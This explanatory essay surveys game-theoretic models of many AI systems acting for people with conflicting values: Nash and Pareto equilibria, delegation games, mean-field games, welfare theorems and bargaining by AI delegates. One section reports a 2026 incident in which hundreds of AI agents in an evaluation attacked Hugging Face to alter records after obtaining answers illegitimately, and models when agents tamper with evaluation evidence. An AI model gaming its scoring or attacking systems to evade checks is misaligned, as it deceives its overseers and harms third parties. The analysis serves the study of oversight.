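# Game-theoretic models of many AI systems among billions of people with different values

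## What is the question, and what does a game-theoretic model contain?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on the choices of others as well as its own. AI safety researchers use it to study what may happen when many AI systems act among people who want different things, specifically who gets what and whether everyone misses an outcome they would all have preferred. Alignment, the degree to which an AI system's aims match those of the people it serves, is usually discussed as a relation between one system and either one person or a "humanity" that wants one thing. This leaves out the conflicts between the wishes of billions of people.

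On 2 March 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, whether anyone had done serious game-theoretic modelling of alignment with numerous and diverse AI systems, billions of individuals and millions of groups. He also asked whether any plausible model let all of them reach a Pareto-efficient equilibrium (both terms are defined below), or whether someone had proved that no such equilibrium can exist. In passing, he equated such an equilibrium with "true" alignment.

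He received one substantive answer. The respondent pointed him to the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict in futures with many powerful AI systems, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports similar work, and a technical paper on Pareto improvements. The respondent guessed that this work often deals with a small number of groups but might generalise. They didn't know of any more realistic models and said the subject was outside their focus.

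That guess about the literature has held up fairly well. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still describes two-player games as the most common way to formalise alignment. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) covers one artificial general intelligence (AGI) facing one unified human authority, and leaves equilibria among many agents to future work. But models with more parties do exist, and a reader needs a few terms to judge them.

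### The parts of a game

A game has players, and each player has a set of strategies and a utility function. A strategy is a complete plan for what the player does every time it has to choose. Together the players' strategies determine an outcome, and each player's utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes that the player prefers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives money, winning, and a feeling of guilt as examples of outcomes. The theory uses only the players' evaluations of the outcome, so it applies equally to selfish players and to players who care about strangers or animals.

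An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) illustrates all the remaining terms. Bill's cap is blue and Rose's is red, but each of them likes the other's colour better. Each must decide whether to keep their cap or give it away without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each values their own cap at 1, the other's cap at 2, and both caps together at 3. In the table, Bill's utility comes first.

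| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If Rose keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. He does better to keep his cap whatever she does, and the same reasoning holds for her. Both keep their caps and get 1, although both would have preferred the swap. Game theorists call any game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which two prisoners must each decide whether to confess. (Arbital, a site of explanatory articles, has the same four numbers in its version.)

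A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. In symbols, a combination $s^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $s_i$,

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*),$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s utility function and $s_{-i}^*$ stands for what everyone else does. Here the only equilibrium is the one in which both keep their caps. The definition covers eight billion players as easily as two, though solving a game of that size takes methods that replace named individuals with a distribution of behaviour.

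An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no available change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The equilibrium is not Pareto-efficient, because the swap would make both better off. The other three cells of the table are all Pareto-efficient.

This result doesn't depend on selfishness. Bill might want the caps for an orphanage and Rose for a hospital, and as long as the numbers stay the same, so does the result. People can do worse as a group by pursuing their goals separately, however generous those goals are. So if people have different values, making them kinder would not necessarily remove the problem. They would also have to come to care about the same things, or about each other's aims.

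If Bill and Rose each send an AI system to trade for them, Bill and Rose are the principals, the people the systems act for. If they can sign a contract that a court will enforce, they can bargain over the outcome before either hands over a cap. The disagreement point is what each party gets if that bargaining fails, which here is 1 each, because both keep their own caps. John Nash proposed that bargainers will settle on the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point, and here that agreement is the swap.

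### Existence and attainment

Miller's phrase "Pareto-efficient equilibrium" combines two questions that people often treat as one: whether a Pareto-efficient outcome exists, and whether players who each pursue their own aims will reach one.

It is easy to show that every game with a finite number of outcomes has a Pareto-efficient one. The outcome with the largest total utility is Pareto-efficient, because any outcome that made one person better off and nobody worse off would have a larger total. This holds for billions of people with any values. The total is only a device for the proof and does not require that one person's utility be comparable with another's. Some games with infinitely many outcomes have no Pareto-efficient outcome, but they are unusual. An example is a game in which everyone receives whatever number one player names, so a larger number would always make everyone better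 off. The impossibility theorems that bear on Miller's question do not contradict this argument, because they limit what rules and procedures can achieve.

The hard part is reaching the better outcome, and that depends on the rules of the game as much as on the players' values. With an enforceable contract, Bill and Rose swap caps. Without one, they keep their own caps if they meet only once. If they meet repeatedly, with no known last meeting, and care enough about the future, each can cooperate until the other cheats and then refuse forever. Nash pointed out in the early 1950s that this is also an equilibrium.

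Obedient AI systems do not change that. Suppose that Bill's system wants exactly what Bill wants, Rose's wants exactly what Rose wants, and both play flawlessly. They face the same table and reach the same outcome, 1 and 1. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, prove more generally that even when each principal controls its system perfectly, the only equilibrium can fall arbitrarily far short of the best welfare the principals could attain. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues more broadly that alignment does not generally compose, so individually aligned systems can form harmful collectives. His argument is about complex societies, which makes it hard to test and more open to dispute than the narrower theorem.

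Sourbut and colleagues also define two welfare benchmarks. "Ideal" welfare is the average people would get if each could have their own favourite outcome at once, and "maximal" welfare is the highest average that any available outcome delivers. For Bill and Rose, the ideal is 3, which would take two red caps and two blue ones. The maximum is 2, and the equilibrium gives 1. The drop from 3 to 2 comes from their conflicting preferences, and no design can recover it while there are only two caps. The drop from 2 to 1 comes from their failure to cooperate, and only this drop counts as inefficiency.

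Efficiency also doesn't require any particular division of goods. The cell in which Bill has both caps and Rose has none is Pareto-efficient, because any change that helps Rose makes Bill worse off. A world in which one person or one AI system owned everything and would lose by sharing would also be efficient, but few people would call that alignment with humanity.

Bargaining alone does not fix this. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) distinguishes the disagreement point from what he calls the no-interaction baseline, which is each party's situation without the other. Suppose that Bill can take Rose's cap by force, at some loss to himself. Her baseline is still 1, but her disagreement point has dropped to 0. She is now better off accepting a payment worth half the cap than refusing, and Bill is better off paying if he loses less that way than by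 fighting. Both prefer the deal to the alternative and nothing is wasted, but Rose is worse off than if she had never met Bill. A Pareto-efficient equilibrium might therefore be necessary for a good outcome, but it is not sufficient, and it is much weaker than the "true" alignment Miller equated it with.

### One dominant system or many

Whether any of this applies to AI depends partly on how many powerful systems there will be. In a multipolar scenario, many AI systems and their users hold power and none dominates the rest, whereas in a unipolar scenario a single system dominates. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare the two with a thought experiment in which every new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. With one dominant system, humanity gets a single draw at those odds. With a large population, about a tenth of the systems will almost certainly be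 aligned. They tentatively judge this safer, since humans would have advocates and could join coalitions, but grant that persistent war among the systems might make humanity a casualty. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds that a single optimiser is a single point of failure, because no other system could check it if its alignment were subtly wrong. The same paper concedes that systems of many actors do suffer coordination failures and that decentralisation alone guarantees nothing. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) gives an economic argument for expecting many agents, based on scarcity and dispersed knowledge. These arguments don't settle which scenario is safer. The expected share of aligned systems in the 10 per cent example is a tenth in both scenarios, so the comparison depends on what an aligned minority could secure for people in the game they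 would be in.

### Four roles for an AI system

An "AI system" can be a different kind of player in different models. In some models it serves many people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes one robot that acts for $N$ humans and must learn their preferences from what they do. The robot maximises an aggregate of everyone's utility, such as the sum, while each human maximises their own. The robot cannot match everybody's preferences perfectly, and people may gain by misleading it about what they want.

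AI systems can also compete for users. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) models one human and several AI providers, each with its own utility function. The providers commit in advance to rules for how their models will converse. The user then chooses an action based on those conversations, and that action determines everyone's utility. The paper solves for Nash equilibria of the game among the providers.

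The system can also be a delegate that chooses actions for one principal. Sourbut and colleagues model this with two games over the same set of actions. The game with the AI systems' utilities determines how the systems behave, and the game with the principals' utilities measures how well the people fare.

Finally, an AI system can be a player with its own goals, and it may or may not give weight to human interests. In Mohseni's model, a human population and an AI population bargain over a stock of resources. The AI's payoff is $(1-\alpha)$ times its own goal output plus $\alpha$ times the human payoff. At $\alpha = 0$, the AI gives humans resources only in exchange for what they provide, and at $\alpha = 1$, its payoff equals the human payoff.

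The measure of alignment differs across these roles. Mohseni uses the weight $\alpha$ and notes that its value depends on the units in which one measures the two payoffs. Sourbut and colleagues rescale the utility functions of principal and agent and compute a distance between them, so that identical preferences score 1. Collina and colleagues require that some weighted average of the utility functions of all providers in the market be close to the user's, so no single provider needs to be aligned. The robot has a separate degree of alignment with each person. A result about "sufficiently aligned" systems in one of these models therefore does not carry over to another without further work.

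### What a toy model can show

These are all toy models, which leave out nearly everything about the world to make one mechanism visible. A single two-by-two table is still enough to refute a universal claim, such as the claim that good outcomes will follow if every AI system faithfully serves its owner. A positive result shows only that the conclusion holds if the assumptions do, and whether they do is a matter for evidence. Mohseni, for example, proves that in his model humans do better than before AI only if they have enough leverage over the AI or the AI is sufficiently aligned with them, but he treats the claim that human leverage will dwindle as AI grows more capable as a premise and argues for it separately.

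A toy model cannot deliver a forecast. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use one to study whether a single AGI will come to dominate. In their model, the leading system can disempower a rival if the time it needs to attack is shorter than the rival's lag behind it plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. The time a system takes to become capable of attack or defence cancels out because the model assumes it is the same for both systems. This is a real and non-obvious insight into the mechanism. But with an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, the probability of a single dominant system is close to 1, while with an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, it is about 0.003. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that nobody can assign these quantities precise values.

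Even when every payoff is known, an equilibrium can poorly predict what players do. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma one hundred times. The equilibrium strategy was to defect every time, but the two men did not follow it. Nash, who commented on a draft of the study, was not surprised, because he thought people could not reason backwards through a game of a hundred moves.

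## How can a game with billions of players be written down and solved?

The table for the game between Bill and Rose has four cells with two utilities in each, so eight numbers describe the whole game. With more players, the table grows very quickly. If $n$ players have two actions each, there are $2^n$ combinations of actions, and the table needs one number per player for every combination, or $n \times 2^n$ in all. Ten players need 10,240 numbers, and thirty players need about 32 billion. For eight billion players, the number of cells would itself be about 2.4 billion digits long.

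A modeller therefore has to assume that most of the payoff table is redundant. The usual assumption is anonymity, meaning that a player's payoff depends on its own action and on how many others choose each action, but not on who those others are. In a game with $n$ players and two actions, anywhere from 0 to $n-1$ of the others may choose the first action. That makes $n$ cases for each of the player's own two actions, so $2n$ numbers describe its payoffs. With 30 players, that is 60 numbers each, or 1,800 in total. If all players have the same payoffs, one list of $2n$ numbers is enough, and in a large population a formula in the share $x$ of players who choose an action can replace the list.

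Anonymity is a plausible assumption for traffic, prices and overloaded servers, but a poor one for alliances, threats and grudges, which depend on who did what to whom. A world with a few AI developers and billions of users would have many interactions of both kinds.

### Existence and computation

Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise between actions. In 1973 David Schmeidler proved a similar result, under some technical conditions, for a continuum of players who are each too small to affect the total. He also showed that these games have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises if each player's payoff depends only on its own action and the average of everyone's actions.

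These theorems hold for players with any mixture of aims, so differences in values do not prevent an equilibrium from existing, even among billions of people. However, the theorems do not guarantee that an equilibrium is efficient. In Bill and Rose's game, the equilibrium guaranteed by Nash's theorem is the wasteful outcome.

In the mid-2000s computer scientists proved that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players. Every problem in the class PPAD has a solution, because a path leads to it from a known starting point, but the path can be exponentially long and nobody knows a reliable shortcut. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

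If no computer can find the equilibrium of an enormous game in a reasonable time, there is little reason to expect billions of people and their AI systems to reach it by adjusting to one another, so the equilibrium may be a poor prediction of what they will do. But PPAD-completeness concerns the worst case, and equilibria can be easy to compute in games with enough structure.

### Responding to a distribution

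Mean-field games assume that players are anonymous and that each one is too small to affect the rest, so a player needs to know only how the population as a whole is behaving. The name comes from statistical physics, which uses the same approximation for very large numbers of particles.

Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games*, defines an equilibrium as a strategy $\hat\alpha$ and a population distribution $\hat\mu$ that satisfy two conditions. If $J(\alpha, \mu)$ is the cost to one player of using strategy $\alpha$ while the population behaves as $\mu$, the conditions are

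$$J(\hat\alpha, \hat\mu) \le J(\alpha, \hat\mu) \ \text{ for every } \alpha, \qquad \hat\mu = \text{the distribution that results when everyone uses } \hat\alpha.$$

The first condition requires $\hat\alpha$ to be a best response to the population's distribution. Under the second, when everyone plays their best response, the resulting distribution is the same one they were responding to. A distribution with this property is called a fixed point.

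Besides anonymity, the standard theory assumes homogeneity, which means that all players have the same cost function and the same rules for how their situation changes. They can still be in different situations, such as being rich or poor, and act differently as a result.

Real populations are finite, so the mean-field equilibrium is only an approximate solution to the real game. Under suitable conditions, if all $N$ players use the mean-field strategy, none can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching, and $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. Equilibria of the finite games also converge to the mean-field equilibrium in some models, but Laurière notes that this is generally harder to prove. The approximation therefore improves as the population grows, which makes a game with eight billion players easier to handle than one with thirty.

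### A congested AI service

A small example shows how this works and why efficiency is harder to establish than existence. Suppose everyone in a very large population can use one shared AI service. A person's benefit from it, $v$, is uniform on $[0,1]$, so a tenth of people have a benefit below 0.1, a fifth below 0.2, and so on. The service slows down as more people use it, which reduces each user's payoff by $x$, the share of the population using it. People who don't use it get 0.

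A person uses the service if $v$ is greater than $x$, and the share of people for whom this holds is $1-x$. In equilibrium the share that people respond to must equal the share that their responses produce, so $x = 1-x$ and $x = 1/2$. Average welfare per person is

$$\int_{1/2}^{1} \left(v - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) dv = \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

This is too much use. Each user takes into account the delay they suffer but not the delay they cause to others, which is an externality. If only the share $x$ of people with the highest benefits use the service, welfare is

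$$W(x) = \int_{1-x}^{1} v\, dv - x^2 = x - \tfrac{3}{2}x^2,$$

which is largest at $x = 1/3$, where it equals $1/6$. That is a third more than in equilibrium.

The textbook remedy is a toll. If the operator charges each user $1/3$, the person with $v = 2/3$ loses $1/3$ to delay and pays $1/3$ in toll, so they are indifferent between using the service and staying away. The third of the population with higher benefits use it, and everyone else stays away. The toll raises $1/9$ per person, averaged over the whole population. Suppose money and benefits have the same units, and the operator returns the revenue in equal shares to everyone, users or not.

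| Benefit $v$ | Before the toll | With toll and equal rebate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | 0 | 1/9 | +1/9 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | $v - 1/2$ | 1/9 | $11/18 - v$ |
| above 2/3 | $v - 1/2$ | $v - 5/9$ | −1/18 |

Total welfare has gone up by a third, but everyone with $v$ above $11/18$, about 39 per cent of the population, is worse off. These are the people who value the service most. A smaller toll doesn't solve this, because the keenest users lose $\tau^2/2$ under any toll $\tau > 0$ whose revenue is shared equally among everyone.

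To make the toll a Pareto improvement, the operator must base payments on each person's $v$. Before any rebate, people with $v$ above $2/3$ each lose $1/6$ from the toll, those between $1/2$ and $2/3$ lose the $v - 1/2$ they used to gain, and the rest lose nothing. Full compensation takes $5/72$ per head and the toll raises $8/72$, so the operator can compensate everyone and have $1/24$ per head left to share out. But nobody else can see a person's $v$, so someone with a benefit of 0.1 could claim 0.9 and collect $1/6$ despite losing nothing.

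The operator could use past behaviour as a rough guide instead. A flat payment of $1/6$ to everyone who used the service before the toll costs $6/72$ per head, which leaves something for the non-users too, and nobody is worse off. But this works only if people do not expect the payment, because otherwise some of them will start using the service just to qualify.

The same example shows how the obvious method for solving mean-field games can fail. Laurière describes an iteration that starts from a guess about the population, computes everyone's best response, updates the guess and repeats. If the first guess is that 20 per cent of people use the service, 80 per cent will want to, so the next guess is 80 per cent. Then only 20 per cent will want to, and the guesses alternate forever. The iteration typically converges when each round brings any two guesses closer together (a "strict contraction"),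 but in this example each round keeps them the same distance apart. A common remedy is to average successive rounds, which gives $1/2$ immediately. Real users whose AI assistants all reacted to yesterday's congestion could get stuck in the same cycle, so people may not reach an equilibrium even when it is unique and easy to calculate.

### Players who differ

The people in this example differ in a single number, and they all suffer equally from congestion. The values of billions of people differ much more than this, and mathematicians have extended the theory in several ways to handle such differences. Laurière surveys the main extensions. In a multi-population game, each of several groups has its own cost function, and each player responds to the distributions of behaviour in all the groups. A graphon game has a continuum of types and a function that specifies how strongly each type affects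 every other. A major-minor game adds a player whose individual actions affect the whole population. A government or a leading AI developer would be a natural choice for this player.

These extensions need further conditions to guarantee an equilibrium. In *Kernel-Based Heterogeneous Mean Field Games on a Continuum Type Space*, Wang and Xia (2026) study players whose types vary continuously and who each respond to a weighted average of all the other players' situations. The weights can differ for every pair of types and need not be symmetric. They prove that an equilibrium exists if the overall strength of interaction between types is below a threshold. The proof uses Schauder's fixed-point theorem, a result about continuous maps, and is similar in approach to the earlier existence proofs. Uniqueness requires a separate condition, roughly that the types' reactions to one another are not self-reinforcing.

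These conditions are sufficient, so an equilibrium may well exist even when they fail. But weak interaction is a substantial assumption when powerful AI systems let people affect one another more. If there are several equilibria, the model also needs a way to predict which one people reach, and the equilibria may differ greatly in who does well.

The more practical approach is to sort people into groups and treat everyone in a group as the same. Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, calculate what this costs. They start from $N$ players who may all be different and divide them into $K$ groups. They replace each player's payoffs and dynamics with those of a common group model, solve the resulting mean-field game, and have every real player use the strategy calculated for their group. They measure the error by "exploitability", which is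 the most that a player could gain by changing only its own strategy, and which is zero for everyone in a Nash equilibrium. Their main theorem is

$$\text{average exploitability} \;\le\; \epsilon_0 + \epsilon_{\text{MF}} + \epsilon_{\text{heter}}.$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the exploitability left over from solving the mean-field game imperfectly. The term $\epsilon_{\text{MF}}$ comes from treating finite groups as infinite and shrinks as the groups grow. The term $\epsilon_{\text{heter}}$ comes from the differences between players and their group model and shrinks as the groups become finer.

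There is a trade-off in the number of groups. Cont and Hu illustrate it with firms of two types that differ in one cost. When there are few firms, a single averaged group can have the smaller error bound, because splitting leaves too few firms in each group. Above a certain number of firms, the single group always has the larger bound. This threshold falls as the two types become more different and more evenly mixed. With billions of players, $\epsilon_{\text{MF}}$ is tiny for any modest number of groups, and heterogeneity accounts for nearly all the error.

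If players differ in one characteristic that is uniform on $[0,1]$, the heterogeneity error falls in proportion to $1/K$, so ten times as many groups give a tenth of the error. Balancing the two errors suggests using about $N^{1/(d+1)}$ groups, where $d$ is how many numbers it takes to describe a player's situation and action. For eight billion players and $d = 3$, that is about 300 groups. This figure is only a rough illustration, because it leaves out the constants and Cont and Hu offer the formula only as a rate that their bounds suggest. It also assumes that people differ in only one way, when they differ in many. Finding out how many groups are enough would require survey evidence on people's values.

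The theorem bounds the average gain from deviating, not the most that any one player could gain, which is a bigger limitation for questions about everyone's welfare. If the average gain across eight billion people is one thousandth, eight million of them could each gain 1 by deviating while the rest could gain nothing.

The congested service shows how much averaging can hide. Suppose a modeller replaces the whole population with a representative person whose benefit is the average, $v = 1/2$. This person is indifferent when half the population uses the service, so the model gets the equilibrium share right, but it puts welfare at 0 instead of $1/8$. It also implies that a toll of $1/4$ with an equal rebate would make everybody better off by $1/16$, whereas 39 per cent of people lose from the rebated toll in the full model. If real people followed the averaged strategy and used the service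 with probability one half, they could gain $1/8$ on average by deviating, and those with the highest or lowest benefit could gain $1/4$.

Using two groups, with benefits of $1/4$ and $3/4$, fixes most of this. The model then gives exactly the right equilibrium share and welfare, and it includes people who lose from a toll with an equal rebate. A model can therefore show a conflict of interest without representing everyone individually, but only if it puts people on opposite sides of the conflict into different groups, so the modeller has to know roughly where the conflicts are before choosing the groups.

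### A mean-field model of a real incident

Such models can be tested on simulated populations of language-model agents, but Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, used a record of real events. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were in contact with one another during an internal evaluation, and 684 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Graber models each agent's decision about whether and when to join.

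Every agent in the model wants a passing score and already has a correct answer, which it got illegitimately. It doesn't know whether the scorer checks how agents got their answers. If the scorer does check, the agent will fail unless someone alters the record. If the scorer doesn't check, the agent will pass anyway, and joining an attack can only put that at risk. At any moment the attack is worthwhile on these terms if

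$$\pi\,(\psi + \varepsilon a M) > (1-\pi)\,\eta.$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\pi$ | the agent's belief, as a probability, that the scorer checks |
| $\psi$ | the rate at which a single attacker can fix its own record |
| $a$ | the rate, per attacker, at which the group finds a fix that works for everyone |
| $\varepsilon$ | the weight an agent places on the benefit to the group |
| $M$ | the fraction of the agents present at that time ($\overline{M}$ at its peak) |
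| $\eta$ | the rate at which an attacker expects termination and a score of zero |

Solving for $\pi$ at the peak population gives the threshold

$$\pi^{**} = \frac{\eta}{\eta + \psi + \varepsilon a \overline{M}}.$$

At or below this belief, no agent attacks, and Graber proves that no other equilibrium exists there. As an illustration, if $\eta = 0.5$, $\psi = a = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.99$, the recorded peak of $\overline{M} = 0.474$ puts the threshold at about 0.25. The threshold would be $1/3$ if the agents cared nothing for the group. Above $1/3$, every agent attacks at some point. Between about 0.25 and $1/3$, some agents may attack and others not.

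The formula implies that the more firmly agents believe in a check, the more reason they have to tamper with the evidence. Telling them that nobody will check removes the motive but defeats the purpose of the evaluation. Graber prefers a record that nobody can alter, which makes $\psi$ and $a$ both 0. The threshold then rises to 1, so an agent that sees any risk in attacking won't attack unless it is certain of a check, however much it cares about the group. Graber admits that this is close to true by definition, since an attack in the model is useful only for altering the record. Still, it means that an evaluator who can secure the record doesn't need to know what the agents believe or how much they care about one another.

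The simplest version of the model, in which all agents hold the same belief, fitted the data worse overall than a plain S-shaped curve with no mechanism behind it. It roughly matched the share of agents that attacked and the hour at which attacks surged, but it could not produce a phase of about 32 hours in which a stable minority attacked and the others held back.

The model fit better once Graber gave the agents a range of beliefs and added the recorded times of six discoveries, each of which made attacking more useful. In the last version, an agent attacks from the start if it puts the probability that the scorer checks above 0.91. Each discovery lowers that threshold and leads another group of agents to attack, until the only agents not attacking are those who put the probability below about 0.135. Graber had chosen six features and their tolerances in advance, and this version matched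 five of the features within those tolerances.

| Feature | Record | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents that ever attacked | 0.567 | 0.582 |
| Share attacking during the stable phase | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| Hour at which half of those present were attacking | 129.5 | 131.5 |
| Most agents to start attacking in one hour | 100 | 117 |
| Attackers' median time left to run, as a multiple of the others' | 3.9 | 2.9 |
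| Share attacking late in the episode (the miss) | 0.917 | 0.833 |

This good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Unlike the S-shaped curve, the model used the times of the discoveries as input. Nobody measured the agents' beliefs, so Graber assumed a distribution and adjusted it until the results matched. He warns that the best-fitting parameters of the simple version are not estimates of anything, and he has not proved in general that an equilibrium exists or is unique. When he used the real arrival and exit times, his search for equilibria alternated between guesses, as in the congestion example, and he had to average the rounds.

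Surprisingly, the agents in the last version do not affect one another. Each one watches the public discoveries and acts when its own threshold is passed. The model still reproduces a surge in which hundreds join within a day, although such a surge looks like a bank run, where each person who joins gives the next a stronger reason to join. All the agents want a passing score, and they differ only in their beliefs and in how long they have left. The incident is therefore a test of whether mean-field methods can describe a large population of AI systems, but it offers no evidence about populations with conflicting values.

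The model cannot produce the discoveries themselves. Graber tried to make them arise from the agents' own efforts by assuming that they arrive faster when more agents are attacking. This failed for two reasons. No agent searches until an attack has begun, so the prospect of a discovery cannot start one. Once an attack has begun, other agents who foresee a discovery do better to wait for it than to help, because it will be a public good. In these runs, the improvement in capability typically came about 20 hours after the surge it was supposed to explain.

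According to the record, a dozen or so agents made the discoveries and directed others, about a hundred reproduced and packaged the results, and roughly 700 used them. A mean-field model treats its players as interchangeable and individually negligible, so it cannot represent one agent whose discovery changes the options of hundreds. Graber says his model describes the agents that responded, and he leaves a version with a few major players who make the discoveries to future research. A mean-field model of a world in which a few AI developers decide what billions of people respond to would have the same limitation. It would have to take the developers' decisions as given or include the developers as major players with their own aims.

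## When does trade among people with different values end efficiently?

Competitive markets are the best-understood model in which billions of people with different preferences reach a Pareto-efficient outcome. Each person responds to prices, and everyone's responses together determine those prices. As in a mean-field game, nobody has to keep track of particular individuals.

### The first welfare theorem

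A competitive equilibrium consists of a price for every good and a bundle of goods for every person. Each bundle is the best that the person can afford by selling what they started with at those prices, and together the bundles use no more than exists. According to the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto-efficient under four conditions:

- Everyone takes prices as given, because nobody trades enough to move them.
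- There is a market for everything people care about.
- There are no externalities, so each person's utility depends only on their own bundle.
- Nobody is satiated, so some small addition to their bundle would always make them better off.

The proof is short. Let $p$ be the prices and $\omega_i$ what person $i$ starts with. Suppose that the equilibrium is not efficient, so some other allocation gives each person a bundle $y_i$ that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Whoever is better off could not have afforded their $y_i$, or they would have bought it. For everyone else, $y_i$ must cost at least as much as they had to spend, because otherwise they could have bought it and used the change for something extra. Adding up over everyone gives

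$$\sum_i p \cdot y_i \;>\; \sum_i p \cdot \omega_i.$$

The new allocation therefore costs more than everything in the economy is worth. That is impossible, because it only rearranges the goods that exist.

This proof, like the earlier one that an efficient outcome exists, holds for any number of people with any values. But it assumes that a competitive equilibrium exists, and proving that requires further conditions.

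Suppose Bill and Rose each own one unit of land and one unit of computing. Bill puts a weight of 0.75 on land and Rose puts 0.75 on computing. With $L$ for land and $C$ for computing, their utilities are

$$u_B = L^{0.75}C^{0.25}, \qquad u_R = L^{0.25}C^{0.75}.$$

Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas form. Someone with such preferences spends a share of their wealth on each good equal to that good's weight. If both goods cost 1 per unit, each person has 2 to spend. Bill buys 1.5 units of land and 0.5 of computing, Rose buys the reverse, and together they buy exactly the two units of each good that exist. Each one's utility rises from 1 to about 1.14. They gain because they want different things, and would have had no reason to trade if their weights had been the same.

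### Large populations and the core

Two people are not really price-takers, since either could hold out for a better deal. If Rose bargains hard enough, she might leave Bill with 1.37 units of land and 0.39 of computing. His utility is then still 1, while hers is 1.27. This outcome is also efficient, and Bill cannot do better by walking away.

Bill can get a better deal if there are more people. If a second Bill and a second Rose have made the same bad deal, the two Bills can offer one Rose exactly what she has now. The three of them own three units of each good, so this leaves each Bill with about 1.19 units of land and 0.69 of computing, for a utility of 1.04. If the Bills then give her a little of their gain, all three are better off trading without the second Rose.

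Economists define the core as the set of allocations that no coalition can improve on for its members using only what they own. In 1963 Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved that as an economy grows by adding copies of the same types of people, the core shrinks toward the set of competitive equilibria. In 1964 Robert Aumann proved that the core equals that set when there is a continuum of traders, who may all be different. In a large population, price-taking can therefore result from everyone's freedom to make a better deal with someone else, and need not be assumed as part of people's psychology.

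But the core rests on the strong assumptions that coalitions form at no cost and that a coalition that leaves is unaffected by what everyone else does. The second assumption fails for air pollution, since neighbours who form a coalition still breathe the same air as everyone else on their street. It also fails when people have preferences about how others live, because one person's choices are then an externality for another.

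### Bargaining over what has no price

The congested AI service was inefficient because nobody paid for the delay they caused. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the people affected could often settle such problems themselves. In the version now known as the Coase theorem, if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient outcome regardless of who holds the right at the start. But bargaining usually has transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements. For small harms to many people, these costs easily exceed what is at stake.

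Several recent works claim that AI delegates could change this. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines that everyone has a delegate that knows their preferences and can negotiate with millions of others. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that making it cheaper to enforce agreements, check identities and find out what people want would make new kinds of market practical, but they leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the programme thesis of a British research funding agency, proposes cryptography and secure hardware that would let delegates make contracts without a middleman. ARIA is putting nearly £50 million into the programme and plans an arena in which AI agents will run organisations in a small economy.

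Krier's main example is a delivery truck that wants to use a residential street. Suppose the street has 40 households. The fumes bother 39 of them by two pence each, and the last has a child with asthma and would want £1.50. Today the council either closes the street to trucks or lets them all through, because nobody will draft a contract over two pence. With delegates, the dispute could go as follows:

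1. The law settles who starts with the right. Say the residents can refuse entry.
2. Each household's delegate works out what it would accept and broadcasts a price. The total is £2.28.
3. The truck's delegate compares this with the cost of a detour. If the detour costs £3, it pays, and if the detour costs £1, it goes around.
4. If the truck enters, an automated escrow account releases the money to the residents.
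5. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to reach a hospital, the delegates drop the price to zero or below.

Now suppose the truck has the right to drive through and the detour costs £1. The residents would pay up to £2.28 to avoid the fumes, so they can pay the truck to go around. In this example of the Coase theorem, the truck takes the same route under either rule, and only who pays changes.

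But the result depends on what people can afford. If the family with the asthmatic child is poor and can offer only 20 pence, the residents can raise just 98 pence and the truck drives through. Krier accepts that starting rights can change both the outcome and who ends up richer. He would start with existing legal rights and leave changes to democratic politics.

A household could also hold out for an absurd price. For a similar dispute over a building, Krier suggests a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the least they would accept, and software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Members have less reason to exaggerate because they risk losing the deal and all receive the same payment. Krier would also tax people on the value they claim. But a member whose figure sets the common payment can still gain by exaggerating, which is one reason bargaining can fail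 with many parties.

### Unequal wealth and unequal delegates

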